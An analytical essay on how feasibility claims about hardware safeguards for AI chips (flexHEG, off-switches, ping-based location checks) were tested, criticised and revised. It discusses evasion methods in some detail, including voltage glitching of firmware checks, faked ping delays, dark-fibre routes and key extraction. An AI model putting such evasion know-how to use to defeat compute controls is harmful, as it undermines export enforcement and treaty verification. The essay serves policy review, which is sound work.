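Two of the RP2350's five weaknesses had no remedy on chips already sold. A new revision fixed most of the five about a year after launch, according to heise online's *Raspberry Pi has revised the RP2350 microcontroller*. An AI chip with a similar flaw could stay in data centres for years, and a government that had already exported a million of them could do little but wait for replacements.

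Copying the contest for AI chips would cost more. Anyone can afford to ruin a few dozen RP2350s, but an AI chip can cost tens of thousands of dollars. If organisers gave ten teams five chips each, at an assumed $30,000 per chip, the hardware would cost:

10 × 5 × $30,000 = $1.5 million

That is small compared with the cost of the flexHEG roadmap, but few independent researchers could pay it themselves. The eligibility rules also matter, because a treaty works only if every party believes the test results, and a contest that excluded one party's engineers would not persuade that party's government. Each side would probably want its own team to attack the same hardware.

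### What a failed attack is worth

Sceptics of red-teaming say that a failed attack proves very little. The RP2350 is good evidence for them, since it survived the first month and then fell to four separate entries. But how much a failure proves depends on who failed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chip has a 50% chance of containing a serious flaw, and that a team would find such a flaw 40% of the time. If the team finds nothing, the chance that the flaw exists falls only to:

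(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5) = 37.5%

If a flaw is 50% likely to exist and the team would find it 90% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance that it exists to about 9%. If the testers' skill, access, budget and time are recorded, a failed attack gives a rough lower limit on the resources a successful one would need.

Organisers can also make failed attacks more informative. Raspberry Pi began a second contest in July 2025, for attacks on a different protection, and had no winner after almost six months. *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2* explains that the company then switched off one layer of defence, asked entrants to report partial progress and extended the deadline to 31 October 2026. If skilled people still fail with a layer missing, there is more reason to trust the remaining layers. However, a reader commented below the post that the $20,000 prize was too low to attract people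 with the right skills, and it's hard for outsiders to tell whether a prize goes unclaimed because the chip is strong or because the prize is too small.

Designers worry that early testing will discredit ideas they are still improving. They are right to worry about headlines. A flexHEG prototype without its enclosure would probably fail quickly against anyone who could touch it, and the headline "AI chip safeguard hacked in a day" would be accurate but misleading. The remedy is to state with each result which version was tested and which protections were in place, as Raspberry Pi did.

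Raspberry Pi ran a contest to find weaknesses in its chip before customers used it widely in secure products. When a reader asked whether the contest publicised ways to break the chip, Eben Upton, who runs the company, agreed that it did. He added that the best strategy may change as more devices with serious flaws come into use. That favours testing proposals early, when a published flaw would expose only a few prototypes. After a national rollout, officials would be under pressure to keep the same flaw quiet.

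### Trusted execution environments under attack

In 2024, researchers called for independent testing of trusted execution environments (TEEs). Independent research in 2025 and 2026, including work covered in Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), found that people with physical access to a machine could defeat the TEEs in leading commercial processors.

This is a serious problem for any proposal in which a hostile owner's chip vouches for itself.

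Governance papers from 2026 are broadly consistent with the finding, but it's unclear how far it influenced them. Ansari still defines a TEE as protecting code and data from "even the hardware owner", which describes what TEEs are meant to do better than how they have performed. Ansari's rating is more careful and puts TEEs that are good enough for governance in the "requires R&D" tier. Ansari supports the rating with general limits identified by an industry group, such as information leaks and the need to replace hardware when its cryptography becomes outdated. Those limits would have justified the same rating before the new attacks.

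Tee and Happel come closer to avoiding the problem, because their fingerprints don't depend on a stored key, but the research they cite on extracting keys dates from 2021 and 2023. Another group avoids relying on a processor that both sides must trust, mainly because it is so hard to prove that nobody tampered with a chip during design or manufacture. Whatever the reasons for these designs, a broken TEE would harm them less than it would harm the usual proposals.

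### Attacks on paper

That second design also shows what authors can learn by attacking their own work before they build it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that all data entering or leaving a data centre must pass through. The gateway records a short cryptographic fingerprint of the data. Inspectors can later pick fingerprints at random and require the operator to produce the matching data in a secure facility, where a second computation checks it. The design is meant to stop an operator from running a secret job and getting the results out.

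Arithmetic can settle some of the doubts about this. If one record in a thousand is false, then 3,200 random checks will catch at least one with probability:

1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰ ≈ 96%

Storing a year of output from 100,000 chips would cost at most about €22.5 million, which Cankaya and colleagues estimate is under 1% of the cost of a data centre that size.

Cankaya and colleagues are equally specific about what remains wrong. One leak that the gateway doesn't close could carry tens of megabits per second from a fully used cluster. At 10 megabits per second, an operator could smuggle out 108 gigabytes a day, enough for an AI model with about 50 billion parameters stored at two bytes each. The design also assumes that the gateway is the only way out of the building, and leaves guarding the building to others. They ask the research community to build a demonstration device, which would give a hardware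 team definite numbers to test. They expect this to take a small team of engineers a few months.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) also starts from a hypothetical attack. It warns that firmware controls could fail if a sophisticated attacker found a single weak point, and argues for an off-switch made of thousands of small security blocks scattered across the chip. This removes the single weak point, but it helps much less if an attacker who has learned to defeat one block can defeat the rest with little extra effort.

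### How pessimistic is the Oxford report?

The most ambitious paper exercise is a July 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, ask which AI agreements states could verify under deliberately unfavourable conditions. They make two pessimistic technical assumptions:

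- Developers can spread the training of a large model across distant data centres with little loss of efficiency, so the rules have to cover small sites too.
- Algorithms may improve quickly, so a given amount of computing power could soon produce a much more capable model.

Their other two assumptions are political:

- Militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work.
- Treaties may have to regulate even that work in detail, so inspectors need to check it without learning the secrets.

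Harack and colleagues intend their proposals to work even if all four assumptions hold. Their conclusions vary a lot by type of agreement.

| Example agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks, or share AI chips | Yes, if the sender can tolerate the risk of misuse | The same |
| Pool resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
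| Detect and respond to computational emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computations in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The executive summary says that states could implement many AI agreements verifiably today. The table supports this, but the agreements it lists as verifiable today are about sharing and pooling. Rules on what a data centre may compute, which most hardware proposals are meant to enforce, are marked "no" for today and "yes" for later. The later "yes" depends on large investments. In one scheme, states would install specialised verification hardware in data centres and build a separate data centre, checked by every party, to run confidential tests.

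The four assumptions all make the inspectors' job harder, but they don't include somebody breaking the inspectors' equipment. Harack and colleagues do accept that every verification tool is imperfect, and they recommend combining tools to cover one another's weaknesses. After the TEE findings, it seems reasonable to add a fifth assumption, that a state can defeat any single device it possesses. The "yes" for data centres might still hold under that assumption, because several independent checks are harder to fool than one. But that answer remains a well-argued prediction until somebody tests it by attacking the equipment.

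### Granting that the hardware works

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten accept most of the technology but challenge the policy argument. They assume that inspectors could control a known data centre using on-chip mechanisms, cameras, measurements taken outside the chips and reruns of declared jobs. If doubts remained, the inspectors could cut the power. A broken TEE would weaken this arrangement but not defeat it.

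Undeclared data centres are the weak point. Satellites reliably find sites that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100-class chips, but may miss smaller ones. The research group Epoch AI, which looked only for large sites, had located facilities holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that owned them. Of the rest, it attributed about 1.1 million to China and nearly 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. If a tenth of that last group were hidden, they could fill more than 30 sites of 10,000 chips each.

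Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as dangerous AI comes to need less computing power, finding hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to fail. Harack and colleagues' two technical assumptions describe much the same future, in which small sites matter and each chip achieves more. Most of the chips inspectors would have to find in a treaty's first years already exist, so a perfect enclosure on next year's chips would not help find them.

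## Do authors correct or revise their feasibility claims?

A successful attack or a good objection improves a feasibility claim only if the authors then revise it. CNAS and flexHEG's designers have both revised their claims since early 2024, but they did so in new documents and left the old ones unchanged, so what a policymaker believes may depend on which document they find.

### What readers of the original see

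Authors can revise a claim in at least four ways, and most of them don't reach people who have only the original.

| Kind of revision | What the authors do | What readers of the original see |
|---|---|---|
| Formal correction | Attach a dated notice that says what was wrong | The correction |
| New version | Replace the text under the same title | The new text, if they download it again |
| Successor paper | Publish a new document with a narrower or different claim | Nothing, unless somebody adds a link |
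| Separate note of caution | Warn elsewhere about how people are using the claim | Nothing |

CNAS's web page for its January 2024 report has no correction notice. CNAS suggests four other items to read there, but not its December 2024 paper on the same subject. A visitor therefore reads that "much of the required functionality" already exists, and sees nothing on the page to show that CNAS said "some" eleven months later.

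That isn't necessarily a lapse. A formal correction is for an error, and a judgement that later shifts may have been reasonable when the authors made it. Formal corrections are better suited to slips like one in the April 2025 report by Petrie and Aarne. They estimate how much of an H100's computing power it would take to encrypt data on the link between the chip and its host computer. They get the right answer, about 0.5%, but the sum they print uses the speed of the chip's memory, which would give 11%. With the link's own speed, which they give elsewhere as 128 gigabytes per second, the sum is:

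128 × 10⁹ × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 0.5%

Here 75 is the number of operations needed to encrypt each byte, and the chip can do 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. A one-line notice would fix the slip, but a change of mind about whether a foreign state could break into the chip needs a fuller explanation.

It can also be hard to tell what changed between versions of a paper. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), the memo that pitched flexHEG to funders and engineers, is marked "v1.2" but has no list of changes. Readers would need a saved copy of an earlier version to find out whether any of the promises had changed.

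Raspberry Pi set a better example after its hacking contest by telling the public which of its security estimates it had lowered and that the contest was the reason.

### CNAS in January and December 2024

CNAS's December paper says that it "summarizes this previous work", meaning the January report, and adds recommendations. The two texts differ in several places, although most readers would take that description to mean that the findings were the same.

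| Subject | January 2024 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Features that already exist | "Much of the required functionality", on various chips, including AI chips | "Some of the functionality", on existing AI chips |
| Work still to do | Gaps could likely close with "moderate development effort" | The technology "could be further developed" |
| Security | Existing technologies "need to be hardened" for uses such as export enforcement | They "must be significantly hardened" against well-resourced attackers |
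| First step | Firmware that adds an early operating licence to exported chips | Mechanisms that are "implementable immediately", such as country-level location checks |
| Main request to government | Get mechanisms built into all export-controlled data centre AI chips | Fund research, reward it through export licensing and develop standards |

"Much" and "some" describe different sets of chips, so the change from one to the other is not necessarily a retreat. In January, CNAS counted features found on many kinds of chip, including those in iPhones, while in December it counted only what AI chips had. The January summary also says, further down, that current AI chips have "some components of this architecture, but not all", so the December text may only have given the narrower statement more prominence. Both texts go on to say that chips from leading firms have "many of the features needed".

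The security wording also changed less than it seems. Both texts explain, in almost the same words, that commercial products aren't typically designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access. The December authors added "significantly", but they also described a stronger adversary, and a chip can be expected to need more protection against a rich attacker than against an ordinary smuggler. The January authors were stricter in one respect, since they said that export enforcement itself would have to wait for hardening.

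The later paper, from December, is more cautious about the technology in general but bolder about one use of it, location checks. CNAS says that policymakers should look for mechanisms they can implement immediately, and gives the example of a location check that would help enforce export controls. It doesn't name an adversary in that sentence. The January summary doesn't propose location checks at all.

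New research probably explains the bolder claim better than any review does. Brass and Aarne published their favourable paper on location checks between the two reports. Aarne had co-written the January report and gave feedback on the December one.

The largest change is in what CNAS wanted the government to do. In January it asked for an executive order and sketched one design, in which a security module would stop a chip from working without up-to-date firmware and, where required, a licence. In December it described a wide range of designs, "some valuable, some ill-advised", and cited the Clipper chip as an ill-advised one. It called the mechanisms "underexplored" on high-performance AI hardware and warned that rushing them could force "acute trade-offs between security and usability". A congressional aide reading the December paper might think about funding research rather than the mandate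 suggested by the January report.

These changes could have happened without a reviewer changing anyone's mind. Tim Fist is the only person who wrote both texts. His co-authors in January were Onni Aarne and Caleb Withers, and in December Burga and Chilukuri, who may have weighed the same evidence differently. The December paper is also a primer for policymakers, with less room for detail. That could explain why its executive summary leaves out the estimate of 18 months to four years, but not the addition of the word "significantly", which made the sentence longer.

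Rohlf's April 2024 critique would have pushed CNAS in the same direction, but his most distinctive points don't appear in the December summary, and CNAS kept the iPhone comparison he had criticised. The more cautious wording, the new recommendations and the bolder claim about location are therefore all unlinked changes under the four grades of evidence, and the iPhone comparison is no change.

### Heim's warning about advocacy

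Lennart Heim, one of seven authors of RAND's January 2024 paper on hardware-enabled mechanisms, separately warned against advocating the mechanisms confidently too soon. He was addressing the policy debate, not the RAND or CNAS reports, so his warning was not a retraction of the RAND paper.

A warning like this covers selective quotation, which a correction can't. If a campaigner quoted only the encouraging half of CNAS's January findings, CNAS would have no error of its own to correct.

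Heim also gave feedback on CNAS's December paper and could have made the same point there. The paper's warning against rushed implementation fits his concern, but many careful readers would have asked for that. The paper also calls one mechanism ready to implement immediately, which is the kind of confidence he was worried about. The warning is therefore at best a change that weakly matches his concern.

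### The flexHEG designers bring back inspections

FlexHEG gives a cleaner comparison because the same four people wrote the main reports in 2024 and 2025, so a change of authors can't explain the differences. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) gave an interim assessment of the design in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* on 23 August 2024, the same month as the memo. In April 2025 they published an overview, and Petrie and Aarne published the accompanying technical report.

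| Question | August 2024 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Does flexHEG need inspectors and a register of chips? | No, according to the memo | Probably, for early devices |
| Can the chip check every rule by itself? | The software is a big challenge, but "entirely solvable" | Unlikely to be feasible |
| Can designers limit future rules? | Likely, for example with a permanent fallback version | Most likely not on early devices |
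| Can states break the best enclosures? | Unclear | Likely |
| Is some version of flexHEG feasible? | The authors are confident | The authors are confident |

The first row is close to a reversal. A main attraction of flexHEG in the memo was that each chip would enforce the rules privately, so nobody would need a central register, a way to locate chips or even human inspections. By April 2025, Petrie and colleagues had concluded that inspectors would have to visit at least some of the devices, and would need a register of who owned them and where they were. Without inspections, the whole system would depend on the rule-checker, the update process and the tamper protection all being practically flawless, and nobody could justify that much trust in a technology before it had been widely used.

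The two claims in the second row differ in scope. The interim report called the software problem solvable when discussing jobs such as limiting the size of a training run or requiring safety tests. As a fallback for harder cases, it suggested that inspectors study signed records afterwards. Petrie and colleagues later judged it unlikely that checking could be fully automatic, with no help from outside the chip. For example, if a computation searches software for security holes, the chip can't tell whether its owner means to repair the holes or exploit them. They also doubt that anyone can yet define many safety properties precisely enough for a chip to test them, but they still expect a chip to manage narrower jobs, such as counting operations.

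Limiting future rules turned out to be harder than it had seemed. Chip owners might reasonably fear that a government would use updates to impose ever stricter rules, so the interim report suggested letting every chip return to a permanently approved version with one basic rule, such as a maximum cluster size. In April, Petrie and Aarne pointed out a major drawback. If somebody found a security hole in the permanent version, nobody could fix it on a chip whose owner refused to cooperate.

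A more ambitious approach would limit what all later updates could contain. The designers would need a formal language for writing rules, exact definitions of terms such as "backdoor", and a layer of firmware that nobody could ever change, so it would have to be right the first time. Dalrymple asked for such limits in his talk, and two months later he co-authored the overview that called them most likely infeasible on early devices.

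### "Unclear" becomes "likely"

The change about enclosures is confined to one sentence. Both technical assessments say that, judging by the public literature, the best secure enclosures are very difficult to get past. The August 2024 assessment then says it is unclear whether nation-states could do it, whereas Petrie and Aarne conceded in April 2025 that nation-states likely could.

In the later report, Petrie and Aarne don't say what new evidence led to the change. The revised claim also conflicts with a passage a few pages earlier, where they still call it unclear how the most highly certified devices on sale would fare against state-backed attackers. They may have updated one passage and missed the other.

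This matters a great deal for flexHEG, which is supposed to resist states. Yet the executive summary of the April overview doesn't mention the new judgement. The August summary said that further research would have to determine whether flexHEG could be secure enough without making chips too expensive or slow, which left open the possibility that no version would ever be good enough. The April summary said that early versions might have to compromise on security. This suggests that later versions will overcome the problem, although it sounds more cautious than the August statement.

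### An open revision, with no reviewer named

To their credit, Petrie and colleagues tell readers in a note on the overview's opening pages that they have broadened the definition of flexHEG, and refer them to an appendix for the reasons. A section of the appendix headed "Feasibility Problems With the Original Vision" sets out what Dalrymple first proposed, which parts now look infeasible, and why. Of the revisions discussed here, this comes closest to a proper public correction.

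The note also says that the appendix shouldn't be relevant to people who haven't read the earlier work, but somebody new to flexHEG would also want to know that it will probably need inspectors. The main text includes inspections and a database of chips when it sketches how an international system might develop, but it doesn't present them as a change.

The four authors say only that they came to these views "in the process of writing this report", and don't credit a review, a test or a critic. The August 2024 workshop on hardware security is an obvious possible cause, since Petrie co-wrote the paper that came out of it. In that paper, O'Gara and colleagues call for stronger protection against physical attacks by well-resourced actors, possibly including states. That would fit the new sentence about enclosures, but it fits the appendix much less well, because most of the reasons given there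 concern privacy, politics and the difficulty of writing rules for a machine.

The acknowledgements don't settle the question. The interim report thanks nine people, and the April overview thanks the same nine and twelve more. The added names include Aaron Scher and Ben Harack, who have both written about how states could verify AI agreements. Either might have raised the need for inspections, but nothing in the overview confirms this. Gabriel Kulp and Will Hodgkins, two more authors of the workshop paper, are on both lists, so their involvement was not new in 2025.

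The appendix therefore counts as an openly declared revision but an unlinked change. The sentence about enclosures is also an unlinked change, and the authors didn't declare it. This classification may be unfair to the people who commented, since a good comment can easily become part of "the process of writing". One sentence in the acknowledgements about what each group of readers had changed would have supplied the link.

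### What happened to the 2025 prototypes?

The memo also included a prediction that, given "a consolidated R&D effort", its authors could demonstrate and document "compelling prototypes" by the end of 2025. They used colours to rate each component from TRL 2 to TRL 6, and wanted all of them to reach at least TRL 7 by the end of the effort. This is more specific than most readiness statements about AI chips.

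The interim report, from the same month, seemed to give a longer timeline, with research and development taking several years. It also required that the design could be manufactured at scale within two to four years. When the authors assessed their design against that requirement, they wrote that factories could make the processor and the self-disabling parts with standard processes, and that secure enclosures had been made before. This is some evidence that factories could make the design, but it doesn't show that they could do so within four years.

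An early prototype appeared well before the deadline. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, reports a successful demonstration in November 2024. In the same month, flexHEG projects received about $4 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute. But the post adds that flexHEG was not ready for deployment and had no active projects at the time of writing. The proof of concept described in the interim report, made from off-the-shelf parts for under $5,000 a unit, was never meant to meet all the security requirements.

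TRL 7 is a firmer standard for judging the memo's prediction than "compelling", because nobody can test whether a prototype is compelling. In April 2026, Ansari still placed flexHEG in a tier that covers TRL 2 and 3. By the TRL 7 standard, the authors missed their target, but they had made it conditional on a consolidated effort without saying how large that effort had to be.

In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne added the missing labour estimates for each part of their $10 million to $100 million roadmap.

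| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Adapt tamper-evident enclosures to data centres | 2–10 |
| Study existing processors that could check the rules | 2–4 |
| Design an open rule-checking processor | 10–40 |
| Record accurately what the chips compute | About 24 |
| Check those records automatically | 14 or more |
| Total, before putting the parts together | 52 to 92 or more |

The end of 2025 was about 16 months after the memo. Finishing even 52 person-years of work in that time would have taken 39 people working full-time from the first day. The $4 million was also less than half of the lowest budget. The comparison is a little unfair, because a working system is a bigger job than a set of prototypes, but it still suggests that the memo's date depended on a much larger effort than the reported funding could pay for. A reader in August 2024 couldn't have known that, because "consolidated"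 doesn't indicate how many people the project needs.

### Eleven questions, eight months later

The interim report ended with eleven research questions, and the April reports follow up on several of them. One question, how to follow a calculation spread across many chips, became the project in the table that needs about 24 person-years. Another was whether a reduced version of flexHEG would be quicker to deploy. Petrie and Aarne answered that the most promising part for outsiders to modify is the network card, which connects AI chips to the rest of the cluster and is already replaceable by data centre operators.

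The interim report had leaned towards having a chip disable itself with thousands or millions of tiny one-time switches scattered across it. In April, Petrie and Aarne called this method highly effective but said that it has to be part of the chip's design from the start, so it can't protect chips that companies have already bought. For those, they suggested capacitors that would destroy critical circuits with a surge of voltage.

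Some estimates kept the same number but gained a better justification, a change that readers would miss if they compared only the headline figures. In August the authors estimated that encrypting all the fast traffic between chips would take about 3% of an H100's computing power. They based this on 60 operations per byte, a figure they credited to Wikipedia and to Claude, Anthropic's AI model. In April, Petrie and Aarne worked out the number of operations from the structure of the cipher, added the computation needed to confirm who had sent the data, and again got about 3%.

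The question of how secure the best enclosures are is only partly answered, because the cost of breaking one is still unknown. The April reports don't go through the eleven questions in order, so readers have to match findings to questions themselves. A one-page table could have listed each question as answered, changed or still open.

### Petrie's second off-switch

In 2024, James Petrie published an idea for an off-switch for AI chips that manufacturers could deliver as a firmware update. His September 2025 paper, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, still describes this as the fastest way to deploy a hardware-backed off-switch, but its warning about sophisticated physical attacks on a single weak point also covers the earlier design.

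The weakness comes from relying on a single check. When a chip starts up, it checks that its firmware has the manufacturer's signature. An attacker can load altered firmware and disturb the chip's voltage at the moment of the check, which may make the chip accept the altered firmware.

In Petrie's new design, each of the thousands of security blocks makes its own check. The block generates a random number and sends it, usually through the chip's owner, to whoever authorises the chip's use. The authoriser returns a licence that is valid only for that number, and the block tops up its own allowance. This allowance works like the one in an ordinary operating licence, except that it starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. If the allowance runs out, the block stops doing some small but essential job, such as directing data. Nobody has to send an "off" signal, so a smuggler gains nothing by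 disconnecting the chip from the internet.

To use the chip without permission, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie also suggests mixing several kinds of block, some with different cryptography and some with none, so that an attack that works on one kind may fail on the others.

He says the design is mainly meant to stop a secret, well-funded group outside government, such as a $1 billion project, from unlocking more than 10,000 chips. Resisting a state is the more ambitious goal.

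He also acknowledges the remaining obstacles, though none of them appears in the abstract. Leading chip designers would have to cooperate, and new hardware takes years to design and manufacture. Each chip would have to send out about 10 kilobytes of data to request its licences, which could worry the operators of isolated data centres. Outsiders would need to examine the design, the factory and the handling of the keys before they could trust it.

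The interim report of August 2024, which Petrie co-wrote, already called firmware a "faster but less secure option", so the record doesn't support the view that he only later discovered his first idea was insecure. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne described the voltage attack and cited an account of a laser attack on Raspberry Pi's RP2350 as a source. The laser attack was tested on real hardware, but the RP2350 contest can't have been what alerted Petrie to the danger, because the interim report had proposed sensors against both voltage and laser attacks before anyone won the contest.

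The September paper therefore doesn't change Petrie's claims about firmware, except that the warning now appears in the introduction. The greater security comes from a different mechanism, which only future chips could have. A government that wants an off-switch on chips it has already exported would still have to use the firmware version.

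## What did review do to the claims about tracking AI chips?

Petrie revised his off-switch mostly in front of specialists. The claim that software can check where a chip is has reached a much wider audience. In 2024 it was the main finding of Brass and Aarne's IAPS paper, which called such checks "both feasible and relatively cheap". By December 2026 a bill in Congress relied on the claim, a university research centre had compared the method with the alternatives, a trade association had disputed the claim, and Nvidia had announced that some customers must use its own location tool. Some of those who took up the claim were reviewing it, while others were trying to sell a product or to pass or stop a law.

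### What did the first price cover?

Brass and Aarne put the cost at under $1 million "to set up and maintain for several years". The price therefore includes running the landmark servers as well as installing them. A footnote gives what they call "extremely tentative back-of-the-napkin calculations": $1,500 to $3,000 to set up each server, then $2,000 to $6,500 a year to keep it in a data centre. For 36 servers over three years, the low and high totals are:

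36 × ($1,500 + 3 × $2,000) = $270,000

36 × ($3,000 + 3 × $6,500) = $810,000

At the higher rate, five years would cost about $1.3 million, so the claim depends a little on what "several" means.

The later IAPS estimate that Transformer reported was $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, or $7.5 million to $37.5 million over the same three years. Both the number of servers and the price per server had risen.

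| | 2024 paper | Later IAPS estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | Several dozen at most | 100–500 |
| Yearly cost of each | $2,000–$6,500, after set-up | About $25,000 |
| Total | Under $1 million for several years | $2.5–$12.5 million a year |

The new estimate may include more servers because network researchers needed that many for good accuracy. The seven-professor memo cites studies that used 80 and 450 landmarks, close to the two ends of the new range. But the higher price per server matters more. Even 500 servers at the old maximum rate would cost $3.25 million a year, about a quarter of the new maximum. Brass and Aarne had recommended hardened servers in locked racks, connected directly to the data centre's fibre, and the estimate in their footnote may have been too low for such equipment.

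The footnote also covers only servers. The system would also need software for the chips, a unique secret key in every chip, and people to investigate the chips that fail the check. Brass and Aarne list the software and the keys as requirements but expect the landmarks to be the most expensive part. That may be true of building the system, but running it would also mean paying the investigators. They would work for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export-control agency, whose resources Transformer describes as extremely constrained. If the system checked a million chips and wrongly flagged 1% of them, BIS would have 10,000 chips to investigate. Most of these would be grouped in a few data centres, which would make the work easier, but the salaries could still exceed the server bill.

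The system would still be inexpensive compared with the trade it would police. AI Frontiers cites a Bloomberg report of one scheme that sent more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. So "relatively cheap" still seems fair, even though the figure behind it now looks much too low. A legislator could ignore the difference when deciding whether to support the idea, but not when writing the agency's budget.

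### The evidence behind "feasible"

Most of the research that Brass and Aarne relied on came from cloud computing. It was meant to catch a company that had promised to keep a customer's data in one country and then moved it somewhere cheaper. They point out that such a company resembles only the mildest of their three adversaries.

They also used public measurements of internet delays, which don't always increase with distance. The average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than the one between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. A chip in its declared location can therefore look very distant, and a regulator can't easily tell whether a slow reply comes from a bad route or from cheating.

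Smugglers can fake a chip's location by delaying its replies. Brass and Aarne cite research in which attackers used such delays to shift a machine's apparent position by up to 1,000 km, with a 74% chance of escaping detection. They propose a time limit, so that a chip that replies too late fails to show that it is outside the forbidden country. Delay then prompts the regulator to investigate instead of giving the chip a false location, which is a good reason to prefer the narrow country check to a general search.

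Speeding up the replies is more promising for a smuggler. Companies rent out spare optical cable, known as dark fibre, which avoids the congestion and detours of the ordinary internet. Brass and Aarne estimate that a line from Kaliningrad, in Russia, to Gdansk, in Poland, would cost $7,800 to $117,000 a month, so this attack doesn't need a state's budget. Even at the highest price, a smuggler with 8,000 chips would pay about $175 per chip each year, and the chips in the Bloomberg case were worth around $37,500 each.

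But the chip in Kaliningrad can escape detection only if the regulator has chosen a generous time limit. A limit based strictly on the speed of light in fibre would expose it, though chips that really are in Gdansk might fail too. Brass and Aarne describe both problems but never say which limit their feasibility claim assumes, even though whether the system works near a border depends on that limit.

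A patient reader would find most of these warnings in the paper. The detailed summary says that moderately and highly advanced adversaries could still manipulate even timing methods, and that several questions need answers before the system is viable. The last pages list some of these questions, such as who would run the checks, what laws might prevent them, and where the chips would store their keys. The final paragraph then begins "Despite these open questions" and repeats the main finding almost word for word, with no visible adjustment for the problems listed.

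The one-page summary makes a modest suggestion, that chip companies consider experimenting with the technology on chips that smugglers are especially likely to want. A year later, lawmakers were proposing to require the technology.

IAPS's web page for the paper still had the same finding and price in October 2025, which counts as no change under the grades of evidence used for the other proposals.

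### CSET's four criteria

The most thorough public review of the idea came from outside IAPS. In 2026 Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *Tracking AI Chips*, which Feldgoise explained to Tavenner that October.

CSET requires a good method for locating chips to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. An outsider should be able to confirm the result, the location should be precise enough to be useful, the result should be hard to fake, and officials should be able to run the check again later. A method has to meet all four criteria, so even a very convenient or precise one fails if it is easy to fool.

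CSET applied the criteria to five categories:

- physical inspections
- mail-in inspections
- video inspections
- inventory management tools
- geolocation, which includes satellite positioning, methods that look at which networks a chip connects to, and ping-based checks

CSET passed only physical inspections and ping-based checks. All the other methods fell short on security, and some also failed on verifiability or accuracy. Brass and Aarne agree with CSET about satellites and network data, and cite an attack on network methods that cost less than $120, even less than faking GPS. CSET is stricter about video than Avellar's near-term report, whose only requirement was that a method make cheating more expensive.

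CSET passed ping-based checks on security, but Tee and Happel warn that somebody with physical access may be able to extract the key the check depends on. The two judgements are compatible only if CSET had a limited adversary or a limited purpose in mind, and its purpose does seem limited. Feldgoise told Tavenner that preventing all smuggling would be impossible, and that the aim is to find and disrupt large smuggling rings. Location checks would help by giving BIS leads and by making smugglers spend money on evasion. He added that nobody can know how much smuggling the extra cost would deter.

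A method can be secure enough to give BIS leads and still be useless for a treaty between rival states. If a state extracts the keys from a few hundred chips, BIS still has leads on everyone else's, but the other party to a treaty would have been deceived about the one thing it wanted to know. Quoting CSET's "secure" in an argument about treaties would apply the claim to a different threat model, as people did with the H100's security features.

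### What can 10 million scenarios settle?

CSET compared the two methods that passed by simulating more than 10 million scenarios and estimating what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would find. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than the other method.

The scenarios are combinations of assumptions. Nobody smuggled a chip or sent an inspector. What the simulation can show is whether the answer survives when the assumptions change, and the arithmetic of the comparison helps explain why this one might:

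cost per diverted chip found = cost of checking one chip ÷ (share of chips diverted × chance of catching a diverted chip)

Suppose a landmark network costs $12.5 million a year, the top of IAPS's later range, and checks a million chips, or $12.50 per chip. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that an inspection costs $10,000 and covers 100 chips, or $100 per chip. If smugglers have diverted 2% of the chips and both methods catch all of them, finding each diverted chip costs $625 by ping and $5,000 by inspection. If smugglers have diverted 10%, the costs fall to $125 and $1,000, so pinging costs one-eighth as much as inspection at either rate.

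So the ranking doesn't depend on how much smuggling there is, at least when both methods cover the same chips. This matters because nobody knows the amount. Indictments and journalists have revealed more than ten schemes, which gives a minimum. Feldgoise compares the rest to the hidden part of an iceberg, which could be 50% of the total or 90%.

The ranking does depend on how often each method catches a cheat. With the same invented costs, inspections would be more cost-effective if smugglers could fool more than seven in eight ping-based location checks while inspectors still caught everyone. Ordinary smugglers probably can't do that today, but nobody seems to have measured how often determined ones could. That rate matters most to this comparison, and measuring it takes adversarial tests, which more simulations can't replace.

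A method can be the best value and still not be good. Feldgoise told Tavenner that ping-based checking has "serious limitations that reduce its usefulness", and Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports two of them: CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, and the check can't show who is using a chip.

A location check accurate to within twenty miles can tell Tokyo from Shanghai. But a circle with that radius covers more than four times the area of Singapore, so the check couldn't show that a chip had moved from an approved company's data centre there to a shell company's across town. A more serious problem is that location checks don't show who is using a chip. A Chinese company could rent time on chips in a permitted country over the internet, and those chips would pass every location check because they would be where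 they were supposed to be.

CSET's review did not overturn the 2024 claim, but it reassessed the claim's practical value. Brass and Aarne had compared ping-based checks with other ways for a chip to report its position. CSET compared them with physical inspections and estimated diverted chips found per dollar, a measure an enforcement agency could use. CSET also recommends keeping physical inspections as a supplement, especially for following up leads from chip tracking.

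### "New, untested, and potentially infeasible"

A claim that a mechanism won't work deserves the same questions as a claim that it will: what, against whom, when, at what cost and on what evidence. People tend to ask for evidence that a mechanism will work, but treat a claim that it won't as ordinary caution. A false claim of infeasibility can also do harm, by stopping a government from trying something useful.

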